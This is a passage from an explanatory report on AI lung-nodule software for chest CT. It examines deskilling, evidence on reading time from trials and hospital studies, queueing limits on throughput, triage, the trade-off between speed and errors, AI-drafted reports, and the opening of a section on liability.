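| When the radiologists read the scans | Share of scans with a reported nodule |
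|---|---|
| Before they had used AI | 37.8% |
| Just after stopping, following about 26 months of use | 26.5% |
| After three months without AI | 43.2% |

The drop was mainly in nodules of 5 mm or less, many of which would not have changed a patient's care. The study also had no independent record of which nodules were real, so the drop could mean that the radiologists missed more nodules or that they reported fewer doubtful spots. The first readings were ordinary clinical reports, while the later ones used the images alone. The rate ended above its starting point, which suggests that something besides skill was changing. Still, the quick recovery fits a temporary change in search habits better than a permanent loss of ability. Wu and colleagues warn that detection could suffer when the software is suddenly unavailable.

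There is similar evidence from a colonoscopy study. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures done without AI before they were used to working with it, and in 22.4% afterward. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that the study needs confirmation and that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

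However, AI might help trainees. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, eight radiology residents scored disease severity on 150 chest X-rays. They made smaller errors with AI support and resisted the software's larger mistakes, which are presumably the easiest to notice. Reading each scan before seeing the software's marks would at least keep radiologists in practice at searching unaided, but it would lose most of the time that concurrent reading might save.

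## How much reading time does AI save?

In ordinary practice, nodule software seems to save little reading time, and in some hospitals it saves none. Laboratory experiments have found savings of 18% to 46% per scan, but a randomised trial in a working hospital in Seoul found no saving. Studies of hospital records have had mixed results.

The studies disagree partly because they time different parts of the work. Some time only the search for nodules and the choice of a category. Others time everything from opening the scan to signing the report, including dictation and any phone calls in between. A one-minute saving is large in a three-minute reading but hard to detect in a 20-minute one.

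### Laboratory timings

In one laboratory study that Geppert and colleagues reviewed, the median reading time fell from 160 seconds without AI to 86 seconds with it. Three radiologists and four residents read 160 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) with and without AI. For each scan, they had to choose a Lung-RADS category and point out the nodule that decided it. The reading times therefore didn't include writing a full report or properly examining the rest of the chest.

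The design also favoured the software. Three quarters of the scans were in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4, compared with about 15% in ordinary screening, so the software had far more nodules to measure. The readings with AI also used a viewer built for lung screening, while those without AI used one that resembled an ordinary PACS. Some of the 74 seconds saved may have come from the better viewer rather than the AI's marks.

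In another study in the review, 12 general radiologists took an average of 132.3 seconds per scan without AI and 98.0 seconds with it. They all read the scans without AI first and with it at least 37 days later, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a British comparison in the same review, two radiographers using AI took a median of three and five minutes per scan, and radiologists without AI took ten. This difference is even harder to interpret because the radiographers were taking part in an experiment, while the radiologists were reporting on real patients.

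More recent experiments have also found savings. Kim and colleagues found that DeepHealth's software saved 25.1 seconds per scan, or 18%, after they removed outliers. Their timing did not include report writing. In the 340-scan study, interpretation was also faster when the marks were available from the start, according to *AI Support Enhances Lung Nodule Detection*.

Reading time also depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's results. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a 2023 review, concludes that concurrent reading shortens reporting time, while second reading, which requires an extra pass, lengthens it.

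### The Seoul trial

In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University Hospital tested nodule software on people without symptoms who had chosen to have a low-dose CT as part of a health check-up. They analysed 911 people, with an average age of 62, who were scanned between May and September 2025. Each person was randomly assigned to have their scan read by a radiologist with AI (447 people) or without it (464 people).

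The software, Coreline's AVIEW Lung Nodule CAD, detected, classified and measured nodules and displayed the results in the PACS. One of ten thoracic radiologists read each scan as part of their normal work. The radiologists had one to 25 years of experience after specialist training and reported only uncalcified nodules of 4 mm or more, according to Yee in *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*.

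| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds | 0.23 |
| Scans with a nodule in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 10.3% | 16.9% | 0.03 |
| Scans with any reported nodule | 32.6% | 52.9% | 0.002 |
| Scans with a recommendation for follow-up CT | 7.4% | 15.3% | 0.04 |

In the trial, interpretation took 15 seconds longer with AI. If AI made no difference to reading time, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time, so the trial doesn't show that AI slows radiologists down. It gives stronger evidence against a large saving, because a rough 95% confidence interval, estimated from the p-value, runs from 10 seconds saved to 40 seconds lost. The saving in the laboratory was 74 seconds.

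Doctors had diagnosed no lung cancer in either group after about seven months, which is too short to rule out slow-growing cancers. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether finding the additional nodules helped anyone.

These findings also create work that the measured reading times did not include. Radiologists recommended about eight more follow-up scans per 100 people when they used AI. If everyone returned and each follow-up scan took three minutes to read, that would add about 14 seconds of reading per original scan, roughly doubling the 15-second difference.

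Yee reports two explanations from the researchers: the hospital's existing systems limited how well the software integrated with the PACS, and radiologists may check the software's output more closely when a real patient's care depends on it. Both are plausible, but the trial did not test either.

The additional nodules may be a simpler explanation. If each additional scan with a reported nodule took a little over a minute longer to read, the extra time would account for the whole 15-second difference in average reading time.

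### The Erasmus study

A much larger Dutch study, published in *Radiology* in September 2026, did find a saving. Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared reporting times for one year before and one year after it adopted Veye Lung Nodules, which DeepHealth now sells as DeepHealth Lung. The study covered 39,323 chest CTs, 19,190 from before the change and 20,133 from after it.

The median reporting time, adjusted for differences between the two years, fell 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, this time ran from when someone first opened the scan in the PACS to when the radiologist authorised the final report. The change varied greatly between groups.

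| Group | Change in median reporting time |
|---|---|
| All chest CTs | −14.6% |
| Read by thoracic radiologists | −25.0% |
| Read by general radiologists | −2.6% |
| Referred by lung cancer specialists | −19% |
| Referred by lung specialists | −20% |
| Timed to the heartbeat (ECG-gated) | −41.1% |
| From the emergency department | +7.1% |

*Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) reports the researchers' explanation that the software can help with more of the work on scans from lung and cancer clinics, where finding and assessing nodules is often the main task. They suggest that the gap between thoracic and general radiologists may reflect how familiar each group was with the software and how well it fitted into their work.

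The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. It used logs of the time between someone opening a scan and the radiologist authorising the report, which may have included phone calls or meetings as well as studying the images. If the hospital had reduced interruptions or introduced better dictation software during the same period, this time would also have fallen. The earlier year began in September 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when more patients may have had lung damage that took time to describe.

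The researchers acknowledge that interruptions probably affected the times and that some radiologists may have used the software more than others. They did not assess the complexity of the scans or the accuracy of the reports, so the radiologists may have worked faster partly because the scans were easier or they read them less thoroughly.

The biggest fall in reading time, from 28.5 to 16.8 minutes, was on ECG-gated scans, which doctors usually order to examine the heart or the aorta. Nodules are rarely the main question on these scans, which suggests that something besides nodule detection contributed to the saving of nearly 12 minutes.

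The overall saving of 3.1 minutes is also more than seven times the 25 seconds that Kim and colleagues measured with software from the same company. Their radiologists took only about 140 seconds to read a whole scan without AI. Automatic measurements and comparisons with earlier scans could save more time in a hospital, because radiologists there have to write a full report, but this probably doesn't explain the entire gap.

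The researchers estimate that a hospital with 20,000 to 22,000 chest CTs a year could save the work of about half a full-time radiologist. Saving 3.1 minutes on each of 20,000 scans would total about 1,030 hours, which is consistent with that estimate. The estimate assumes that each minute cut from the logged time is a minute of a radiologist's work. In an editorial published with the study, the radiologist Tae Iwasawa argued for using any time saved to write more informative reports, not simply to read more scans with fewer radiologists.

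### Beijing and the RSNA 2024 pilot

A comparison group can help separate the effect of AI from other changes in a hospital. In Beijing, Liu and colleagues used CT scans of other parts of the body, such as the head and abdomen, which the radiologists read without nodule software. If a new computer system made all drafting faster, times would fall for both groups of scans. The estimated effect of AI is the change in time for chest scans minus the change for the other scans.

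The study covered 185,044 reports by 74 radiologists at the two Beijing hospitals. Liu and colleagues measured reading time from when a junior radiologist loaded the images to when that radiologist submitted the draft. They excluded times under 30 seconds or over 40 minutes to remove computer errors and long interruptions.

| Hospital and type of scan | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
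| Anzhen, chest | 9.22 min | 8.46 min | 6.63 min |
| Anzhen, other | 7.36 min | 7.30 min | 7.39 min |
| Tsinghua Changgung, chest | 6.09 min | 7.18 min | No data |
| Tsinghua Changgung, other | 7.70 min | 7.90 min | No data |

At Anzhen, AI saved an estimated 0.70 minutes per draft in the first year and 2.66 minutes in the second. At Tsinghua Changgung, drafting took an estimated 0.90 minutes longer with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 0.28 minutes saved to 2.08 minutes lost. That hospital adopted AI later, so there are no second-year data on whether its radiologists would also speed up.

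Across the two hospitals, the average time to draft a chest report rose by 0.86 minutes after AI was introduced, but this figure is misleading. Drafts took longer at Anzhen than at Tsinghua Changgung, and Anzhen supplied 21% of the chest reports before AI but 75% afterwards, so the average would have risen even if nobody had slowed down.

Liu and colleagues suggest that radiologists need time to learn to use the software, and that Anzhen's more experienced staff adapted faster. But in their own analysis, AI's effect did not differ significantly between junior and senior ranks, which gives the second idea little support. A change in patients could also explain part of Anzhen's improvement. Chest scans rose from about a quarter of the hospital's reports in the study to nearly half, and if many of the new ones were routine, drafting would have become faster without AI. The researchers found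 that the mix of scans and common abnormalities stayed largely stable, but other kinds of scan are still an imperfect comparison for chest CT during a pandemic.

Even the saving at Anzhen applies only to the junior radiologist's draft, not to the senior's review.

An American pilot study presented at the RSNA's 2024 meeting found a much smaller difference. Nine radiologists in a community practice averaged 13.0 minutes per chest CT without AI and 12.2 minutes with it, a saving of 48 seconds, or 6%. Over 90 days, they read 1,192 scans without the software and 738 with it, according to McKee in the meeting's *Daily Bulletin*. The practice had integrated the software into its PACS and trained the radiologists to use it.

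The researchers called the difference statistically significant, but individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of 11.4 minutes without AI and 10.0 with it. A simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the researchers must have used a different test. If radiologists tended to use AI on simpler scans, that alone could explain the 48-second difference. Baskaran Sundaram, who presented the study, said that the results did not justify widespread adoption of any AI system.

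### Why the results disagree

Nodule software helps with only part of a hospital radiologist's job. A reader in a laboratory study who only has to find and classify nodules can save time on almost the whole task, but a hospital radiologist also has to examine the rest of the chest and write the report. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the reporting-software company Rad AI, says reporting takes up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Chang has a commercial interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would limit how much time a nodule detector can save.

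Software that analyses more of the scan might save more time. Researchers at the Medical University of South Carolina randomly assigned 390 outpatient chest CTs to reading with or without Siemens' AI-Rad Companion, which analysed the heart, lungs and bones. Three cardiothoracic radiologists read the scans during their ordinary work and were timed with a stopwatch. They averaged 328 seconds per scan with the software and 421 seconds without it, according to Radiology Business' *~1 hour a day per radiologist*. Imaging Technology News (2022) gives a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 123 seconds for the saving, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

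This study is the best evidence that AI can save time on chest CT in live practice. But we can't determine from it how much of the 93 seconds saved came from nodules, and it covered only three specialists at one hospital over ten days.

Poor integration, such as having to switch between windows, can cancel a saving of this size. But integration into the PACS is not enough by itself to save time, since the software in the Seoul trial displayed its results there.

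Familiarity also affects how much time AI saves. *AI-Assisted Decision Support and Radiologist Efficiency in CT Lung Cancer Screening* (Munavar Ali, Moriarity and Charron, 2026) measured dictation times before and after an urban academic health system introduced AI for lung screening. The radiologists' median times fell by between 9% and more than 70%, with larger gains among those who had completed training or read more scans. The gains also depended on how fast each radiologist had been before, and someone who had been unusually slow would probably have improved even without AI.

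The same study found that disagreeing with the software lengthened dictation because the radiologist had to complete extra documentation. This happened in about 12% of 1,940 examinations. The extra work also gives a busy radiologist a reason to accept a doubtful result, so a workflow that makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing could save time partly by weakening the review.

False marks take time to check, even when they add no paperwork. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage software can in some ways "slow radiology down", because radiologists have to check whether each detection is real. Langlotz thinks reporting tools save more time, because the radiologist starts with a draft instead of a blank page.

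Software that speeds up measurement can still make reading slower. Suppose radiologists report a nodule on 33 of 100 scans without AI and on 53 with it, close to the rates in Seoul.

| Effect of AI on 100 scans | Change in reading time |
|---|---|
| Saves 20 seconds of measuring on each of the 33 scans | −660 seconds |
| Adds 60 seconds of work on each of the 20 additional scans with a nodule | +1,200 seconds |
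| Adds 100 false marks, which take 8 seconds each to dismiss | +800 seconds |
| Total | +1,340 seconds |

With the software, the radiologists would spend about 13 seconds longer per scan, even though it saved time on every nodule they would have found without it. If the software made no false marks, they would still spend about 5 seconds longer, because they would have more real nodules to report.

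Direct evidence for this pattern comes from chest X-rays, not CT. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 X-rays in ordinary practice. When the software found nothing, they took an average of 10.8 seconds with AI and 13.1 seconds without it. When it detected an abnormality, they took 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without. All of the saving therefore came from X-rays on which the software marked nothing. The radiologists may have saved part of that time by searching less carefully.

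Nodule software can sometimes find more without adding reading time. In *Impact of Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools on Radiologists Reading Time*, Müller, Raaschou and colleagues had an observer time one consultant and one resident as they read chest CTs in 2020. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, AI did not increase their reading time and led to additional findings that needed action in 5 of 40 cases. But with only two readers, the study could easily have missed a modest increase or decrease in reading time.

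Research on other kinds of medical imaging is similarly inconclusive. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) includes 33 studies that timed clinicians in real workflows, and 67% reported time savings. But the review's three analyses pooling 12 comparable studies showed no significant effect.

Commercial interests may also have influenced some of the results. Of the 48 studies in Wenderott and colleagues' review, 19 had a declared, relevant conflict of interest and another six had a potential one, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article. All three randomised studies in the review were at high risk of bias. A hospital considering nodule software would therefore do better to time its own radiologists during a trial period, choosing at random which scans they read with AI, than to rely on a published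 percentage.

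## Why can the process go no faster than human review?

If a radiologist has to review every scan, a hospital can finish scans only as fast as its radiologists review them, however fast the software runs. AI can still speed up the process by shortening the review, or slow it down by giving the radiologist more to check.

### Scans per hour

Suppose the software needs one minute per scan and the radiologist needs three. The software can process the next scan while the radiologist reads the current one, so a finished report comes out every three minutes, or 20 an hour. If a new version of the software takes one second, the first report of the day arrives 59 seconds sooner, but the rate stays at 20 an hour.

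A radiologist who spends an average time *t* on each scan can finish at most 1/*t* scans per unit of time. For the Seoul trial, Yee reports average times of 172 seconds without AI and 187 seconds with it, which limit a radiologist to about 20.9 and 19.3 scans an hour. The difference between the two times could easily be chance. Over eight hours of continuous reading, the limits would be 167 scans without AI and 154 with it, but real totals would be lower because radiologists take breaks.

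Review time limits how many scans each radiologist can finish, but a hospital can finish more by having more radiologists work at once. Ten radiologists who each take 172 seconds per scan can together finish 209 scans an hour, though each scan still takes 172 seconds of a radiologist's time. Where two radiologists review each scan, as in the Beijing hospitals, each scan takes time from both. If a hospital has too few scanners or patients to keep its radiologists busy, review time does not limit how many scans it finishes.

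The limit also depends on a radiologist having to read every scan. If software cleared 60% of scans and a radiologist read only the rest, the same radiologist could handle up to 2.5 times as many scans, assuming the remaining ones took no longer than average. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a comparison of ways to use AI in which the average time was shortest, at 143 seconds, when radiologists read only the scans the software had flagged.

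### How much of the review can software remove?

The table divides an invented ten-minute reading into its parts.

| Minutes per scan | No AI | AI does all the nodule work | The same, plus checking marks | AI does half the nodule work, plus checking marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and measuring nodules | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Checking marks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest of the chest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
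| Writing the report | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Scans per hour | 6 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |

If AI removes a share *f* of the review time, the share 1 − *f* remains, and the radiologist can work at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. In the second column *f* is 0.3, so the maximum speed-up is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. To double a radiologist's output, AI would have to remove half of the review time.

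Checking the software's marks reduces the gain. If checking adds a share *c* of the original time, the speed-up becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *c*), which is above 1 only if the software removes more work than it adds. With *f* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.1, the speed-up is 1.25. The last column, where the speed-up is only 1.05, is probably the most realistic, because the radiologist still has to search for nodules that the software did not mark.

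In the Seoul trial, reading with AI took 8.7% longer, so on average AI added more time than it saved, by about 9% of the original reading time. The trial can't show how large each amount was. AI might have saved 5% and added 14%, or saved 30% and added 39%. The second case would be more hopeful, because better integration or fewer false marks could then recover a large saving. In the Erasmus study, median reading time fell by 14.6%, which would mean AI made reading 1.17 times as fast if it caused the whole drop.

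By the same formula, a nodule detector can do little to speed up a radiologist who spends most of the day on reports. If Jeff Chang of Rad AI is right that reporting takes 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day, software that did everything else would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.25 to 1.33.

Making the software run faster therefore does not raise output, but making it more accurate could, because radiologists would spend less time checking false marks.

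### Reading a scan for every eligible adult

Review time matters most when there are very many scans. *Who is eligible for lung cancer screening, and where are they?* (Haynes, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26.4 million Americans are eligible for screening. The American Cancer Society has a lower estimate of 12.76 million, based on a 2024 national household survey. The table shows how long radiologists would need to read one scan for each eligible person.

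| People eligible | At 172 seconds per scan | At 18.2 minutes per scan |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4 million | 1.26 million hours | 8.01 million hours |
| 12.76 million | 0.61 million hours | 3.87 million hours |

Reviewing scans for 26.4 million people would take about 630 radiologists a year at the shorter review time and about 4,000 at the longer one, if each spent 2,000 hours a year on nothing else.

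The two reading times differ more than sixfold mainly because they measure different things. The 172 seconds come from specialists in Seoul interpreting low-dose scans of people without symptoms. The 18.2 minutes that AuntMinnie reports from the Erasmus study include report writing and interruptions, and the scans covered every reason for a chest CT, including cancer follow-up and emergencies. The Erasmus figure is also a median. The average, which determines total hours, would be higher if a few scans stayed open for hours.

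A third figure falls between them. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, estimated how long trainee radiologists at the University of Chicago spent on chest CTs for suspected blood clots in the lung. They used the time between closing one scan and closing the next, excluding gaps of more than an hour. The averages were 12.1 minutes for scans that showed a clot and 11.4 minutes for the others.

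The Seoul time is the better starting point for screening because the scans are the same kind. It is probably somewhat too low for the United States, where everyone eligible has smoked heavily and more of them will have emphysema, scars and nodules to describe. General radiologists, who would have to read many of these scans, may also be slower than chest specialists.

The number of eligible people is nearly as uncertain as the reading time. Haynes and colleagues had no smoking history for each person, so they combined survey data on smoking with simulated figures for how much people had smoked. They also estimated smoking rates for small groups by averaging those of larger ones, which may hide real differences. The rate for Black men aged 55 to 64, for example, is the average of the rates for Black people, men and people of that age. By their method, about 25% of people aged 75 to 80 are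 eligible, almost the same as at 50 to 54, although smoking becomes less common in old age. They also cite an earlier estimate of 13.5 million, based on a survey that asked for detailed smoking histories. The lower range therefore seems more likely, but the method of Haynes and colleagues does give figures for individual neighbourhoods.

Radiologists now face only part of this workload. Nearly 25% of eligible Americans have been screened, up from 18.2% in 2022 (Stempniak, 2026, *Nearly 25% of eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer*). If all eligible Americans took part, the number of screening scans would roughly quadruple, and the work would recur because screening is yearly. People in Lung-RADS categories 3 and 4A, about 13% of those screened, would also need follow-up scans.

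### Why delays grow faster than workload

Scans start to queue long before radiologists are reading as many as they can, because scans arrive irregularly. A radiologist who has nothing to read at 10 o'clock can't use that time on the five scans that will arrive at 11.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, describe this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In their simplest model, one radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. Scans arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each takes an average time *T* to read. The load, ρ = λ*T*, is the share of the radiologist's time that the scans take up. The wait follows in three steps:

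1. The chance that exactly *n* scans are waiting or being read is ρⁿ(1 − ρ), so the average number is ρ/(1 − ρ).
2. By a rule called Little's law, the average number of scans equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each scan spends in the system. That time is therefore *T*/(1 − ρ).
3. Subtracting the reading itself leaves an average wait of *T*ρ/(1 − ρ).

| Load | Average wait if a reading takes 10 minutes |
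|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 30 minutes |

Going from 50% to 80% load adds half an hour to the wait. Going from 95% to 99% adds more than 13 hours.

Near capacity, small changes in reading time therefore affect waiting time much more than the speed-up formula suggests. At 90% load, 5.4 scans arrive each hour. If AI cuts the reading time from 10 minutes to 9.5, the average wait falls from 90 minutes to 56. If checking the AI's marks lengthens the reading time to 10.5 minutes, the wait doubles to 180 minutes. In both cases the radiologist's maximum output changes by only about 5%. But a hospital that uses the saved time to read more scans returns to 90% load and loses most of the reduction in waiting time.

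Real departments do not exactly match the model, in which scans arrive at the same average rate day and night and the radiologist never hurries or stays late to clear a backlog. A hospital that clears its afternoon backlog by evening will not have a 16-hour average wait, though its radiologists may still be tired.

### Are American radiologists near capacity?

In the United States, the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation rose 27% from 2023 to 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). The figure comes from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute's analysis of 2.9 million Medicare imaging studies of all kinds. Aengus Tran, chief executive of Harrison.ai, claims that these times roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, citing the institute's work.

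In the simple queue, only about 2.4% more scans would raise the total time by 27% for a radiologist at 90% load, so a rise of that size does not mean that radiologists had 27% more work. Outpatient scans are also the most likely to wait, because hospitals usually read emergency scans first. The rise therefore fits a system near its capacity, though it doesn't prove that staffing is the cause.

Economists and radiologists disagree about whether demand for imaging is growing faster than the radiologist workforce. In a 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* article, the Harvard economist David Cutler and colleagues argued that declining use of imaging had let the United States meet demand without more radiologists. The Neiman Institute objected in October that the article relied on data from 2003 to 2016, a period in which Medicare also changed how it counted some imaging (Gonzalez, 2026, *New Commentary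 Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*). Since 2016, Medicare patients have had substantially more CT and MRI scans, and radiologists' workload, weighted for the complexity of each examination, has reached historic highs.

The American College of Radiology founded the institute, so the institute has some interest in showing that radiologists are overworked. Its point about the dates is still strong, because data that stop in 2016 cannot show how busy radiologists are now. Turnaround times have also risen quickly, which should not have happened if each radiologist were reading more scans because of greater efficiency.

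### What triage can and cannot do

Triage software only reorders the queue, so it adds no capacity, and every scan that moves forward makes others wait longer.

Thompson and colleagues' 2023 model shows how the waiting time shifts. In their example, 10% of patients have the disease, the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, and each reading takes 10 minutes. The radiologist interrupts an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives. At 80% load, their formulas give these averages:

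| Scans | Share of all scans | Wait without triage | Wait with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Not flagged | 81% | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
| All | 100% | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

Patients with the disease wait about 36 minutes less on average. The paper reports a reduction of about an hour, which looks too high because the average wait without triage is only 40 minutes. One in 20 patients with the disease waits longer, because the software misses the disease and the scan is read after all the flagged ones.

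Triage helps most when radiologists are busy, as the Chicago study found. Thompson and colleagues examined 11,252 chest CTs for suspected lung clots, taken before and after the hospital introduced Aidoc's triage software. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, it went from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance.

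The difference in load explains the contrast fairly well. Scans of all kinds arrived every 2.17 minutes in working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. With three radiologists and an average reading time of about 6.15 minutes, the load was roughly 94% in working hours and 64% at other times. In the researchers' simulation, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours almost eliminated the benefit of triage, since the load would fall to about 71%. Unlike triage, a fourth radiologist would also shorten the wait for patients whose scans triage does not prioritize.

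The Chicago comparison has weaknesses. The researchers had to discard 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the total, because the recorded report time came before the recorded end of the scan. The later period also included the Covid-19 pandemic. But the simulation, which used reading times from before the software arrived, predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes. The observed savings were 22.2 and 2.8 minutes, close enough to make the explanation credible.

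For lung nodules, saving 20 minutes would rarely matter, because the next step is usually weeks or months away. Triage might be more useful where routine scans wait for days. Thompson and colleagues cite a study by Topff and colleagues of clots found unexpectedly on scans ordered for other reasons, which is also how many nodules are found. With triage, the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. Another study of unexpected clots, by Savage and colleagues, found no significant change.

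When a hospital adds a triage tool for each disease, the flagged scans compete with one another, which brings back part of the original problem. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates such a queue. In the simulation, patients with the targeted diseases can have shorter waits while those with another urgent condition, a type of bleeding around the brain, wait longer. A study that measured only the targeted patients would miss this harm.

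### Does faster reading cause more errors?

A hospital could also raise its output by asking radiologists to read faster. In 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested how this affects errors, using CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Five radiologists each read 12 scans at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. They made major misses on 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at double speed.

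At those rates, a radiologist reading 40 scans a day at normal speed would make 4 major misses. Reading 80 scans in the same time, the radiologist would make about 21. Doubling the speed would therefore increase the number of scans read without a major miss by less than two thirds, from 36 to 59, while major misses would increase about fivefold.

The experiment was small, and doubling the speed is a drastic change. In an interview in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals with a more typical mix of scans. Two critics, Muroff and Berlin, accept small studies as pilots but object to using them as a basis for rules about all radiology practices, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*.

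Records from working hospitals are less consistent. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study of neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain and spine, in which errors were associated with longer reading times.

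These findings do not necessarily contradict the experiment. In ordinary work, radiologists slow down for difficult scans and also make more errors on them. Slow readings can therefore contain more errors even if slowing down prevents some. Sokolovskaya and colleagues set the speed themselves and gave the radiologists scans of similar difficulty at both speeds, so their experiment is better evidence of what would happen if a hospital pushed radiologists to read faster.

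Workload over a whole shift may also matter. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that neuroradiologists read an average of 46.6 examinations on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. Part of this gap arises because reading more examinations gives more chances for a mistake. If every examination carried a 1% risk of error, a shift of 47 examinations would have a 38% chance of at least one error, and a shift of 34 would have a 29% chance. Errors per examination would be a more informative comparison.

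*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* avoids some of this problem by comparing two types of error. In a perceptual error the radiologist overlooks an abnormality, and in an interpretive error the radiologist sees it but misjudges it. Radiologists were reading faster when they made perceptual errors, at 6.01 scans an hour compared with 5.03 for interpretive errors. They were also later in the shift, on average at the 24th scan compared with the 18th. This suggests that haste and fatigue mainly affect the search for abnormalities. The study included only scans with errors, so it does not show how much haste and fatigue raise the total number of errors.

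Failing to notice a lung nodule is a perceptual error. AI marks might therefore protect a tired radiologist against some of the effects of haste, but only for nodules the software marks.

### Could AI-drafted reports raise the limit?

Writing the report takes up much of the time in a hospital reading, so software that drafts it could save more time than software that finds nodules. The FDA gave two report-drafting products its breakthrough designation in 2026. Aidoc's First Read drafts text for chest X-rays, not CT, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The other product, from Harrison.ai, also takes into account the patient's history and earlier images and reports.

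The FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation is a weak sign that a product will reach hospitals. Harrison.ai says in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* that only 16% of devices with the designation have received permission for sale, although two of its own four designated products have. Its drafting software is still restricted to research.

Harrison.ai reports that a draft reduced reporting time by 49% in its own pilot reader study (confidence interval 43% to 54%). If that reduction applied to the entire review, a radiologist could read nearly twice as many scans. If it applied only to the writing, and writing took 40% of the review time, they could read about 24% more. But the time savings that nodule software showed in laboratory studies have shrunk or disappeared in several hospitals.

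A draft also takes time to check. In the ten-minute example, suppose the draft cuts writing time from four minutes to one but takes a minute to check. The review then takes eight minutes, and the radiologist can read 7.5 scans an hour instead of 6. If checking takes three minutes, the draft saves no time.

Checking a draft report properly may take longer than checking marks on a scan. A mark directs the radiologist to one place, but a sentence such as "no enlarged lymph nodes" covers the whole chest, so the radiologist has to look at all the lymph nodes to confirm it. Radiologists who write the report themselves normally look before they write that sentence, but when a draft already includes it, they can easily leave it in without looking.

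Harrison.ai also says that, in an internal test on 14 kinds of finding that need action, its drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This suggests that drafts could make reports more complete as well as faster, provided the radiologist accepts the additional findings. But the figure does not measure how often the drafts included false findings or omitted abnormalities that the radiologist would have reported without a draft.

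Without weakening the review, a draft can save at most the time the radiologist spends writing. In the ten-minute example, even a perfect draft that needed no checking would leave six minutes of looking at images, for a speed-up of 1.67 times. If a hospital reported a larger gain from the same starting point, its radiologists would be spending less time looking at the scan.

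## Who is responsible when the diagnosis is wrong?

In the United States, the radiologist who signs the report is usually the first held responsible for a wrong diagnosis, even when AI software contributed to it. The hospital may be liable too. Holding the software's manufacturer liable is harder, because one missed nodule doesn't prove that a product is defective. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that healthcare providers remain the liable party in most states when they use an AI tool.

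### From a wrong report to a negligence claim

Responsibility for a report is not the same as liability for harm. By signing, the radiologist takes professional responsibility for the whole report, including any measurements that came from the software. But a patient can't win damages just by showing that the report was wrong. In a negligence case, the patient has to prove four things:

1. The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care. Few radiologists dispute this once they have read the scan.
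2. The radiologist breached that duty by reading the scan with less care or skill than a reasonably competent radiologist would have used.
3. The breach caused harm.
4. The harm is of a kind that a court can compensate.

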